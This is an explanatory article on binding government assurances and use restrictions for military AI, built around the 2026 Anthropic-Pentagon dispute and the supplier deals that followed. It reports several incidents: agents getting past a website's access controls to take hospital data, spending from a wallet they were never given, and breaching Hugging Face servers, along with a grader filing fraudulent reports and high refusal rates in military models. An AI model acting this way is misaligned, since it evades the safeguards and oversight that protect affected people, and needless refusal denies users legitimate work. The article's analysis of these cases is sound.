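# Binding government assurances and negotiated use restrictions for dual-use AI systems

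## What use assurances are and how they became an issue for AI

An assurance is a promise that a government gives to a supplier, or to another state, about how it will or will not use something. States have long exchanged assurances over nuclear fuel, weapons and the treatment of extradited suspects. Some companies that sell AI models to military and intelligence agencies now want assurances that the agencies will not use the models for certain tasks. In February 2026, a disagreement over two such tasks led the US government to order its agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

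Assurances matter most for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or policing uses. For example, a camera drone can film a wedding or carry a grenade, and a shop cannot tell from the order form which use the buyer intends. If the shop sells only to people who agree never to arm the drone, that term is a use restriction. If a government buyer accepts the term, the shop has an assurance. AI developers usually set out their restrictions in a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses attached to the model. The developer writes this policy, and it becomes a promise only when the customer agrees to it.

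Law and software limit what the drone does, as does the shop's contract. Aviation law forbids flights near airports whether or not the shop agrees, and software in the drone can keep the motors from starting inside a no-fly zone. Laws, promises and technical protections fail in different ways. A legislature can change the law, or may never have foreseen the use in question. A promise depends on the conduct of whoever made it, and the supplier can act on a breach only after finding out about it. Technical protection works without anyone's good faith, but it covers only what an engineer thought of in advance, and a customer with full control of the machine may be able to remove it.

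Court cases between Anthropic and the government have produced an unusually detailed record of how these limits work for a military AI model. Much of it comes from two rulings. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) was largely in Anthropic's favour. A month later, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld a parallel sanction.

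According to the district court, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions (alignment), safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and customers accept the usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has less protection. Its monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic does not see what officials type into the model, and it cannot alter the model or shut it down after delivery. The court therefore called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit".

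Other accounts put more weight on technical safeguards. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) said Anthropic's two disputed limits were in both the contract terms and the models' built-in safeguards. The D.C. Circuit stressed the restrictions that training puts into Claude, some of which had blocked requests from government users. The accounts are easier to reconcile if the general effect of training is distinguished from the enforcement of a specific clause. Training can make Claude more likely to refuse a broad class of requests, but it does not give Anthropic a control that enforces the surveillance clause in a particular contract.

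### Why a developer cannot fully control a model

In ordinary software, a programmer writes a rule in the source code, and anyone with the code can find it. Developers instead train a large language model such as Claude on massive datasets, gradually adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs resemble the ones they want. The resulting behaviour is spread across all those numbers, so there is no line of code saying "do not select targets" for an inspector to check.

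Anthropic also trains Claude on a written constitution, which the D.C. Circuit described as a set of broad principles such as balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance. Because the principles are so broad, Claude's behavior in many cases depends on whatever patterns it picked up. The district court treated it as undisputed that models like Claude can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals or reflect mistaken judgments in the training data. Such responses are more dangerous when a model acts as an agent, carrying out a chain of actions with little human supervision.

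Testing reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. Before a new Claude model enters operational use, cloud providers and the US Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025; "the Department" below) give it prompts that mimic real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. These tests cover only a sample of situations. If a model fails on one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of showing no failures, but a million requests in service would produce about 100. When a test of 1,000 prompts shows no failures, testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly 3 in 1,000. Even that holds only if the test prompts resemble what users will ask, and war tends to produce requests that testers did not anticipate.

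In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to get the model to do the agency's legitimate work. Models have also done things that nobody wanted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) mentions disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that semi-autonomous models broke into other companies' networks during testing. To fix a delivered Claude model, a supplier has to train a replacement rather than patch it like a word processor, and the evaluation starts again.

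Buyer and supplier draw opposite conclusions from this unpredictability. The Department worried that a model carrying its maker's restrictions might fail to perform during an operation, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that worry as a genuine security concern. The supplier, by contrast, has a reason to seek an assurance. If Anthropic cannot guarantee how Claude will behave when told to choose a target, it can at least ask for a promise that Claude will not be given that task.

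### From the first exceptions to "all lawful uses"

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and at first Anthropic set the terms. In June 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced contractual exceptions to the general usage policy for selected agencies. These allowed the agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons remained. Under its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, Anthropic would tailor restrictions for a government customer only if it judged the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate.

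The business grew quickly under those terms. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, including Palantir, a data analysis company that Anthropic credited with bringing Claude into work on classified networks. In such arrangements the government often contracts directly with one company, the prime contractor, which may supply another firm's model inside its own product. The Department's counterintelligence agency also granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the usage restrictions in force throughout.

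On 14 July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic's was a two-year agreement to build prototypes. In the contracts, which The Intercept obtained through a records lawsuit, all four companies agreed to brief officials on the performance and likely future of their models and to take part in exercises forecasting the models' risks. The Department had thus contracted for the developers' judgment about what their products might do wrong. Some months later, it objected when one developer acted on that judgment.

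Anthropic continued to loosen its rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in October that the company planned to let defence customers conduct cyber operations with Claude, provided a human stayed in the loop. By January 2026, the policy for the Department's partner platforms permitted offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, as well as foreign intelligence analysis. Two original prohibitions remained, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Department's directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

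The conflict began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for giving its staff access to commercial models. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let it, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". A supplier that accepts this term gives up the protection of a separate promise from the customer about use, and relies on the law and whatever technical limits remain. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

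The undisputed court chronology shows that the Department demanded all lawful uses of Claude months before the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, so the operation cannot have caused the demand. Press reports summarised by the Congressional Research Service had said that the Department made the demand after Anthropic alarmed it by asking how the military had used Claude in the operation. The operation may still have hardened attitudes. The Department later cited an Anthropic executive's question about the use of Claude in a military operation as a reason for distrust, although Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had confirmed that the company did not object to the use.

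### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Secretary Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department, made the demand general policy early in 2026. In an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also directed the Department to use models free from usage policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. From then on, Anthropic was negotiating against an order that also covered all its competitors, and exempting one company would have meant making an exception to that order.

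Hegseth described military AI as a race and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He accepted that models may misbehave but judged delay the greater danger. In line with that judgment, other instructions required suppliers to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release and authorized a board that meets monthly to waive requirements not set by statute. Both make the all-lawful-uses term more important, because rapid replacement leaves less time to test each new model, and rules that officials can waive protect less reliably than rules that only Congress can repeal.

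There is a serious argument for the strategy. Without it, an armed force that buys from several developers would have to fight under several sets of company rules, all written by unelected people who could change them. Hegseth made this point to Anthropic more bluntly a few weeks later.

### Drafts, deadline and refusal

From 4 December 2025, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued the matter by email and exchanged draft contract language. Michael later declared that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. He took this as a claim to an approval role in military operations. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Even so, an exception that an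 officer must request by telephone during a crisis is of little use to the officer, so it is understandable that the offer was badly received.

Amodei set out Anthropic's proposed limits at length on 15 January. He wrote that they came from knowledge of how these particular models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), and rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. *Anthropic negotiates with the Pentagon*, from Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the opening of a 15 February message in which Amodei, still trying to clear up misunderstandings, suggested that some of Anthropic's intent had been lost in the exchange of legal language. He eventually objected that the Department's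 draft seemed to remove the two prohibitions completely.

Both men also complained about publicity, to which both sides contributed. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for hard limits on AI abuses within democracies. Hegseth said publicly that the Department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

They met on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that the Department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from certain government purchases on security grounds. Or he might invoke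 the Defense Production Act, a law under which the government could compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different kind of reason for each prohibition. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable to power them, a problem that better engineering could in principle solve. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said that the Department had declined an offer of joint research to improve reliability.

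The objection to mass surveillance would apply even if the model worked perfectly. US agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do so for a whole population. Amodei argued that this is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology. If he is right, terms that permit "all lawful uses" give no protection against the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent.

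He also said Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. The statement conceded that the Department was free to choose another supplier and offered help with the transition.

President Trump announced on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Department and others would have six months to phase it out. According to The Decoder, Michael was still trying to reach Amodei, who was in a meeting with his leadership team and wanted more time. At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with it.

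That evening OpenAI announced an agreement to put its own models on the Department's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Department agreed with two principles, prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that the agreement included both, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026). As Altman described them, these were close to the two limits that the Department had just refused to accept from Anthropic.

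OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) attributed the result to a different mix of protections. The company accepted a clause permitting all lawful purposes, with wording that referred to existing laws and policies. It kept control of the technical protections around its models, such as refusal training and programs that screen requests and answers. It would run the models only in the cloud, where it could update those programs, and would place its own security-cleared engineers with the Department. OpenAI criticised rivals for relying mainly on usage policies, and said it had asked the Department to offer the same terms to every AI company. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed".

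## Deciding whether to ask for an assurance

A developer with complete control over its model would have little use for a customer's promise. The argument for asking starts from the lack of that control and has four steps:

1. The developer cannot guarantee how the model will behave.
2. The harm from any given behaviour depends on the setting: the task, the equipment the model can operate, and the people who check its output.
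3. The customer controls the setting.
4. A promise from the customer about settings therefore replaces part of the control that the developer lacks.

To illustrate the second step, suppose a model confuses two men with similar names once in every thousand requests. An analyst searching an archive might lose an afternoon to the mistake, but a weapon that fires without review would kill the wrong man. The developer cannot reduce the error rate to zero, but the customer can choose not to use the model in such a weapon.

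The customer's control varies with the deployment. Anthropic cannot observe or switch off Claude Gov once the Department has it, so the Department controls almost everything about the setting. A developer that runs its model on its own servers and can update the filters there keeps some control, so it has less need for an assurance.

The argument gives developers a reason to want a promise, but they still have to weigh what it would achieve against what they might lose by asking.

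### Four hazards

A military model can do damage in at least four ways. It can make a mistake in a legitimate task, carry out a harmful order, act against the wishes of both its developer and its customer, or refuse to work during an operation. A government's assurance about how it will use the model helps mainly with harmful orders.

Mistakes are the most ordinary hazard. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military texts about the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. One question was when a unit may attack a target if it expects 15 civilian casualties. The two best models averaged about 95 per cent and the weakest 81 per cent. Most of the models were small or are now out of date, so the best current models would probably do better. But the test was easier than the real work, because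 each question stated the facts and offered a few answers, whereas an analyst in a war has to establish the facts first.

A use restriction reduces the harm from a model's errors only by keeping the model out of settings where nobody can catch them in time. It does not make the model more accurate at permitted work. If the Department promised to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, Claude would still misread intercepted messages as often as before. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues for keeping people involved in decisions to kill partly out of concern that fully autonomous weapons would make inexplicable mistakes, much as coding agents sometimes take reckless steps that no human would consider. Human review can catch such mistakes only if the reviewer has time and independent information, so an officer who approves a machine's target list at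 one name every few seconds adds little.

An assurance matters most when a model works perfectly for an official with a bad purpose. The same contributors described a model that reads every message in a large database and gives each citizen a score for "presumed loyalty". Until now, no agency could pay enough people to read the messages. Rulers have also had to be careful because some soldiers refuse orders to shoot protesters or join a coup. A force of obedient machines would remove that constraint.

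Developers try to train a similar reluctance into their models. Anthropic's constitution directs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this with a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. But *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic does not necessarily train its military models on that text. Trained reluctance can also fail in ordinary models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found frontier models assisting fraud in case studies of autonomous agents.

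A customer's promise addresses harmful orders directly, since the danger comes from what officials choose to do. But an official who would order mass surveillance might also break a promise. In that case, the promise helps only if other people act on it. A government lawyer might object, a subordinate might cite it when refusing the order, or an inspector might find the breach.

Models also do things that nobody told them to do. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own models misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one, a government website blocked an agent's request for data. The agent got past the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records, although the question of whether this was ethical had come up repeatedly in its written reasoning. In another, a model found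 a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

The largest known incident was the July breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

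No promise about use would have prevented these events. An agency could keep its word about surveillance while an AI agent, trying to finish some other task, collected Americans' records without being told to. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, compared a misaligned model on a classified network to an untrustworthy employee with a security clearance. They recommended that the government test each model adversarially under the conditions in which it will be used, monitor it continuously, and add controls to contain a model that evades both. An agency could promise to do all this, but a ban on particular uses does not cover supervision. The ban does limit the damage in one respect, because an agent with no connection to a weapon cannot fire it.

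Refusals worry the customer more than the developer. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for 31 public and three military models on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The highest rate of outright refusal was 98.2 per cent. Johns and colleagues found refusals rare, but they had screened their questions to avoid violence. The refusals they did find tended to concern serious matters, such as when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger the models' safety filters.

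A ban that exists only in a contract does not cause such refusals. Also training the ban into the model can make the problem worse, because training works on broad patterns and the model may then refuse permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones. An assurance could reduce the problem, because a developer that trusts the customer's promise has less reason to train the model to be cautious and can supply a version that answers difficult military questions. Claude Gov, which had contractual limits and lighter safeguards, roughly followed this pattern.

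### Limits that should lapse as models improve

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability and to mass surveillance mainly on grounds of values. A more accurate model is safer in a weapon, but it makes surveillance more worrying because it is better at piecing together a picture of a citizen's life from purchased data.

In practice, each ban has both kinds of reason behind it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded Anthropic's further concern about reliability, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Even a perfectly accurate autonomous weapon would replace a soldier who might refuse an unlawful order, and no improvement to the weapon would remove that objection. A developer therefore needs to separate its reasons before it negotiates, so that it can tell the customer which part of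 a ban would end once a model passed an agreed test and which part would stay regardless of the result.

A restriction justified by the models' unreliability should end once they become reliable enough. If the developer keeps it after that, the customer may reasonably conclude that the developer had another objection all along or simply liked having control. The Department already suspected something similar.

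The incidents of 2026 suggest that it is too early to drop such restrictions, although the evidence is indirect. The cases that OpenAI disclosed in October did not involve weapons, and we can't calculate a failure rate from a list of failures without knowing how many runs went well. But the incidents do bear on whether a system stops at a barrier, which a weapon must do. When the website refused the agent's request for hospital data, the agent treated the refusal as an obstacle to get around.

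These cases also weaken confidence in testing. A second model, used to grade the agent's work on the hospital task, marked some of the agent's responses correct. OpenAI did not learn of three of the four newly disclosed cases until two or three months after they happened, even though it was running the models itself. On 6 October, another OpenAI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring, but Forlini noted that nobody has a sure way to prevent such behaviour.

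To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 engagements, testers need about 300,000 realistic trials without a failure. The Department could reasonably reply that it holds no human gunner to that standard. It is fairer to compare the system with soldiers in the same conditions. Once the system makes fewer and less serious errors than they do, the developer should drop the accuracy part of its objection.

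### The argument from democratic authority

Many of Anthropic's critics hold that a company has no standing to restrict what an elected government may lawfully do. Rozenshtein (2026) made this point in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* by saying that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then decide which missions it could fly. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the Department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

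People who distrust the present administration can also hold this position. Rozenshtein, who distrusts it, asked whether a different president in 2029 should be free to drop xAI if the company refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Anyone who answers yes must also allow the present government to drop Anthropic.

The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, went further in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026). It argued that a company cannot present itself as indispensable to national defence and then claim a right to decide when the country may use its technology. On this view, once a company's products are part of national security operations, the government may treat any conditions on their use as a danger to its supply chain.

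The supplier can reply that a restriction in a negotiated contract takes effect only if the government accepts it, and that a government that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. Rozenshtein also defended a company's right to choose its customers and its terms. A veto would give the supplier power to intervene in particular operations. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) denied wanting that power and described the two bans as limits on "high-level usage areas".

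The F-35 comparison also supports the supplier when a restriction reflects the technical limits of its product. A fighter comes with limits on speed and load based on the manufacturer's tests, and air forces observe them because the aircraft might otherwise break up. A warning that a model cannot reliably choose targets is the same kind of limit. The comparison favours the government when a ban is based on the company's view of democracy.

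In practice, the government may not be able to switch suppliers quickly. Abiri cited reports that the military kept using Claude in its strikes on Iran after the president's ban because it was too deeply integrated to remove. O'Neill's argument is strongest in such a case, since a customer that cannot replace its supplier for months has little choice about conditions the supplier introduces late. Suppliers can address this concern by settling the limits before the military depends on the model and by guaranteeing service during a handover. Anthropic largely did so. Its two bans had applied from the start, the Department, not Anthropic, wanted new terms, and Amodei offered continued supply at nominal cost, with support from the company's engineers.

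Minevich (2026), in *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*, argued that the bans were redundant because federal law already prohibits mass surveillance of citizens and the Department's policy already restricts autonomous weapons. If so, the government would have given up little by accepting them, though even a redundant clause gives a company grounds for a dispute.

Astral Codex Ten found that the law permits more than Minevich acknowledged, and not only with the purchased records that worried Amodei. An agency looking for foreign communications may "incidentally" gather data on millions of Americans and keep it, provided it later searches the data in a targeted way. The directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate", and the Department can rewrite the directive. Anthropic's bans therefore covered some conduct that the law allowed.

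### The argument from operational uncertainty

Commanders need to know that their equipment will work. In a memorandum of 2 March, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Federal judges have since disagreed about this concern.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, made a broader version of the case that doesn't assume bad faith, since ordinary commercial decisions can cause all the problems they describe. A supplier can narrow a military's options by building refusals into a model, updating it, or threatening to withdraw it. If only the supplier can see how the model works, officers may be unable to reconstruct why it refused a request. Over time, they may also come to plan around what their main supplier permits.

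President Trump took a similar position in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in June 2026. According to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, the memorandum requires that suppliers be unable to switch off, weaken or substantially alter a system in service without the government's knowledge and consent. It also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. A developer that asks for an assurance now is therefore asking officials to go against the direction of presidential policy.

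Much of the worry is about technical control. A developer can give that up and still keep a clause restricting use, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. A written clause may even be more predictable than a refusal trained into the model, because officers can read the clause before they plan an operation.

Some uncertainty would remain, because an officer may not know whether a particular search counts as mass surveillance, and a developer that believes the government has broken its promise may stop supplying new models. Precise bans and a long notice period before withdrawal would reduce both problems, as would dropping any requirement that officers call the company for an exception. But a clause can protect people only if it sometimes changes what officers do, so some burden on the military is unavoidable.

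Wei and Shu's own solution is to make models replaceable. The state would own and operate a layer of software around them that assigns tasks, checks the answers and requires human approval before anyone acts. The layer would free the military from depending on one supplier, and could also help enforce an assurance. An agency that had promised a supplier not to use a model for a certain purpose could program the layer to block that use.

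### The argument that Congress should decide

Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic", arguing that Congress writes the laws and agencies follow them. Lawfare, a legal commentary site, quoted him as saying he would not let one company impose policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed".

Several people who do not share his view of Anthropic agree that the limits belong in legislation. Rozenshtein argues on practical grounds that only a statute survives a change of supplier or president. He added that reasonable people disagree about the trade-offs involved. Intelligence agencies may need some automated analysis of public information to find real threats, and autonomous weapons might reduce casualties in some situations.

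Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposed that the executive branch get congressional approval before deploying advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Abiri argued that the use of AI to choose bombing targets is a matter for legislatures, treaties and the public, and should not depend on one chief executive's courage.

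These arguments are persuasive about where the rules should end up, but they leave open what a developer should do in the meantime. In February, Rozenshtein found that Congress had imposed some reporting requirements but no substantive rules on which military uses of AI to allow. Members have since made several proposals, which Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* examines. Michael's appeal to Congress also has a gap, because the Department's rule on autonomous weapons is its own policy, not a statute.

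A contract can set limits on use until Congress legislates, provided that any later statute on the same subject overrides it. Offering this term answers the charge that the developer wants to legislate, but the developer has to be willing to honor it. If Congress openly permitted a use that the developer had banned, the developer would have to lift the ban or stop selling to the government.

Relying on contracts also has drawbacks for the public. In another analysis, Lawfare called the present American approach "regulation by contract" and judged it flexible but profoundly inadequate. Private terms can also make the problem seem dealt with, and so reduce the pressure on Congress to act.

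### Weak assurances as cover for a sale

An assurance that changes little can still do harm if it sounds reassuring. A developer may make a sale it would otherwise have refused, and its staff and the public may stop asking questions. Amodei made roughly this accusation against OpenAI in an internal message on 27 February, calling the protections in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". After the message leaked, he apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

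Astral Codex Ten similarly concluded, in a calmer tone, that the written guarantees in OpenAI's agreement added almost nothing, because the law permitted much of what people feared. It said OpenAI's technical safeguards might do more, but that OpenAI had disclosed too little about them to judge.

A developer can guard against this mistake by asking whether it would make the sale without the clause. If it would, even a weak clause is a small gain. Otherwise, the decision depends on whether the clause is strong enough to justify the sale. Publishing the clause would let outsiders check that judgment. The objection still has some force, because the executives who assess the clause are often the people who want the sale.

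### Selling without limits, and not selling

A developer that decides not to ask for an assurance can sell the model without limits on its use. This avoids a quarrel and keeps the developer close enough to the customer to warn officials about the model's weaknesses. The developer can still train the model to refuse some requests, if the customer accepts that. For everything else, it relies on the law and on officials' restraint. This is reasonable if the developer trusts both, or if the worst uses are unlikely.

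A developer can also decline to sell. Its product then plays no part in any misuse, but a government that wants an unrestricted model can usually get one from another supplier. Rozenshtein objected that Anthropic's stand could not constrain the government, which would simply change supplier. Refusal is most effective when no rival has a comparable model. A developer may also refuse because it feels responsible for what its own product does, whatever others sell.

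Partial sales lie between the two. A developer might offer a model for translation and logistics but not for intelligence work. But if the customer can move the model between networks, that restriction again depends on a promise.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented figures and arbitrary units shows how these considerations combine. Suppose selling a model to the government brings a benefit of 10. Without a restriction, the chance of a prohibited use is 0.2, and such a use would cause a harm of 40. The developer is considering a clause that would halve that chance to 0.1.

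If talks fail, the developer walks away, and there is a 0.9 chance that a rival supplies the government instead. The rival's model is slightly less useful, with a benefit of 8. The chance of a prohibited use is still 0.2, but the rival's safeguards are weaker, so that use would do harm of 50. The government also retaliates against the developer, which does it harm of 3.

| Outcome | Calculation | Expected value |
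|---|---|---|
| Sale without limits | 10 − (0.2 × 40) | 2 |
| Sale with the clause | 10 − (0.1 × 40) | 6 |
| No sale, without asking | 0.9 × (8 − 0.2 × 50) | −1.8 |
| Talks fail | 0.9 × (8 − 0.2 × 50) − 3 | −4.8 |

Asking is worth 6 to the developer if the government accepts and −4.8 if it doesn't, while a sale without limits is worth 2 for certain. If *p* is the chance that the government accepts, asking is better on average when 6*p* − 4.8(1 − *p*) is greater than 2. The developer should therefore ask only if it thinks *p* is above about 0.63.

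The threshold depends heavily on how much the clause would reduce the chance of prohibited use. A clause that cuts that chance by only a tenth, to 0.18, raises the value of a sale to 2.8. Asking is then worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above about 0.89, because the clause's small benefit rarely justifies risking a breakdown.

Retaliation raises the threshold for the stronger clause from about 0.49 to 0.63, so a threat against one supplier can discourage others from asking at all. The threshold also depends on what the developer considers itself responsible for. If it counts the retaliation but ignores whatever a rival's model does, the threshold is about 0.56.

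Asking is a gamble only because the developer intends to abandon the sale if the government refuses. If it could fall back on a sale without use restrictions, and do so without penalty, asking would carry no risk. But a government that knew this would have little reason to agree.

The chance of acceptance is the hardest figure to estimate. Public hostility was a poor guide to the state of Anthropic's negotiation. On 4 March, a day after the company was formally designated a supply chain risk, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here." The calculation also adds a developer's commercial losses to harms that fall on other people, and a developer that gives its own losses too much weight will ask for assurances too rarely.

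The same method shows how a weak assurance can be used to justify a sale that the developer should decline. Suppose that no rival could supply the government, and that the chance of prohibited use is 0.3. A sale without limits is then worth −2, so the developer should decline and accept 0. A clause that cuts the chance by a tenth, to 0.27, raises the sale's value only to −0.8, still worse than declining. But if the executives persuade themselves that the clause will cut the chance by half, to 0.15, they will value the sale at 4 and go ahead.

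## Bargaining when other suppliers accept fewer limits

A government is more likely to accept a restriction if refusing would leave it worse off. If it can quickly buy an equally good model without the restriction, it has no reason to accept. A supplier therefore has more bargaining power when its product is better, switching is expensive, it has few rivals, and the buyer believes the supplier would rather lose the sale than drop the condition.

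Whether a buyer should accept a restriction also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose an agency loses 1 unit of value a month from the uses a restriction rules out. If it switched to another model, it would lose 12 units once, plus 0.5 a month because the substitute is worse. Over one year, the agency loses 12 units by accepting the restriction and 18 by switching, so it should accept. Over two years, it loses 24 either way. Over five years, it loses 60 by accepting and only 42 by switching, so it should switch. A large one-time loss from switching protects a supplier for a while, but a lead in quality protects it for as long as the lead lasts.

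In February 2026 Anthropic seemed to be in a strong bargaining position. Claude was the only model in the Department's classified systems, and a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Scientific American explained that engineers have to remove each integration separately, a replacement has to pass strict security reviews, and operators have spent months learning how Claude in particular tends to fail. One expert told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months".

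Anthropic was also willing to lose the sale, as it showed by refusing. But the Department had more at stake than one contract, because it was also negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI. One official acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for those talks. A concession to Anthropic would have invited requests from the other three companies. In the example above, that raises the monthly cost of accepting the restriction, so switching becomes worthwhile much sooner.

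The Department could also expect other companies to come forward. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, a thesis completed before the present boom, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and concluded that the industry found the Department an attractive customer despite its cumbersome contracting rules.

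### The agreements of 2026

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, moved first. By 23 February it had signed an agreement for classified use of its Grok models on the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). That was four days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI followed on the evening of the deadline itself, and on 2 March announced additional wording on domestic surveillance.

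Google amended an existing contract on 27 April to make its Gemini models available on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", Tom's Hardware reported. The amended terms were looser than OpenAI's. OpenAI kept control of its safety stack, the technical protections around its models, while Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google's contract states a shared view that the system should not be used for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

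On 1 May, the War Department announced eight suppliers for "lawful operational use" on classified networks (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Nvidia seems to have conceded the most. A person familiar with its agreement told Bloomberg that Nvidia would impose no usage policy or licence term beyond what US law and the Constitution require, and that the permitted work included developing autonomous weapons (carried by Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

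| Supplier | Date in 2026 | Broad terms known |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | By 23 February | All lawful use |
| OpenAI | 27 February, additions announced 2 March | All lawful purposes; added wording on surveillance; OpenAI runs its safety stack |
| Google | 27 April | Any lawful government purpose; no veto; safety settings adjusted on request |
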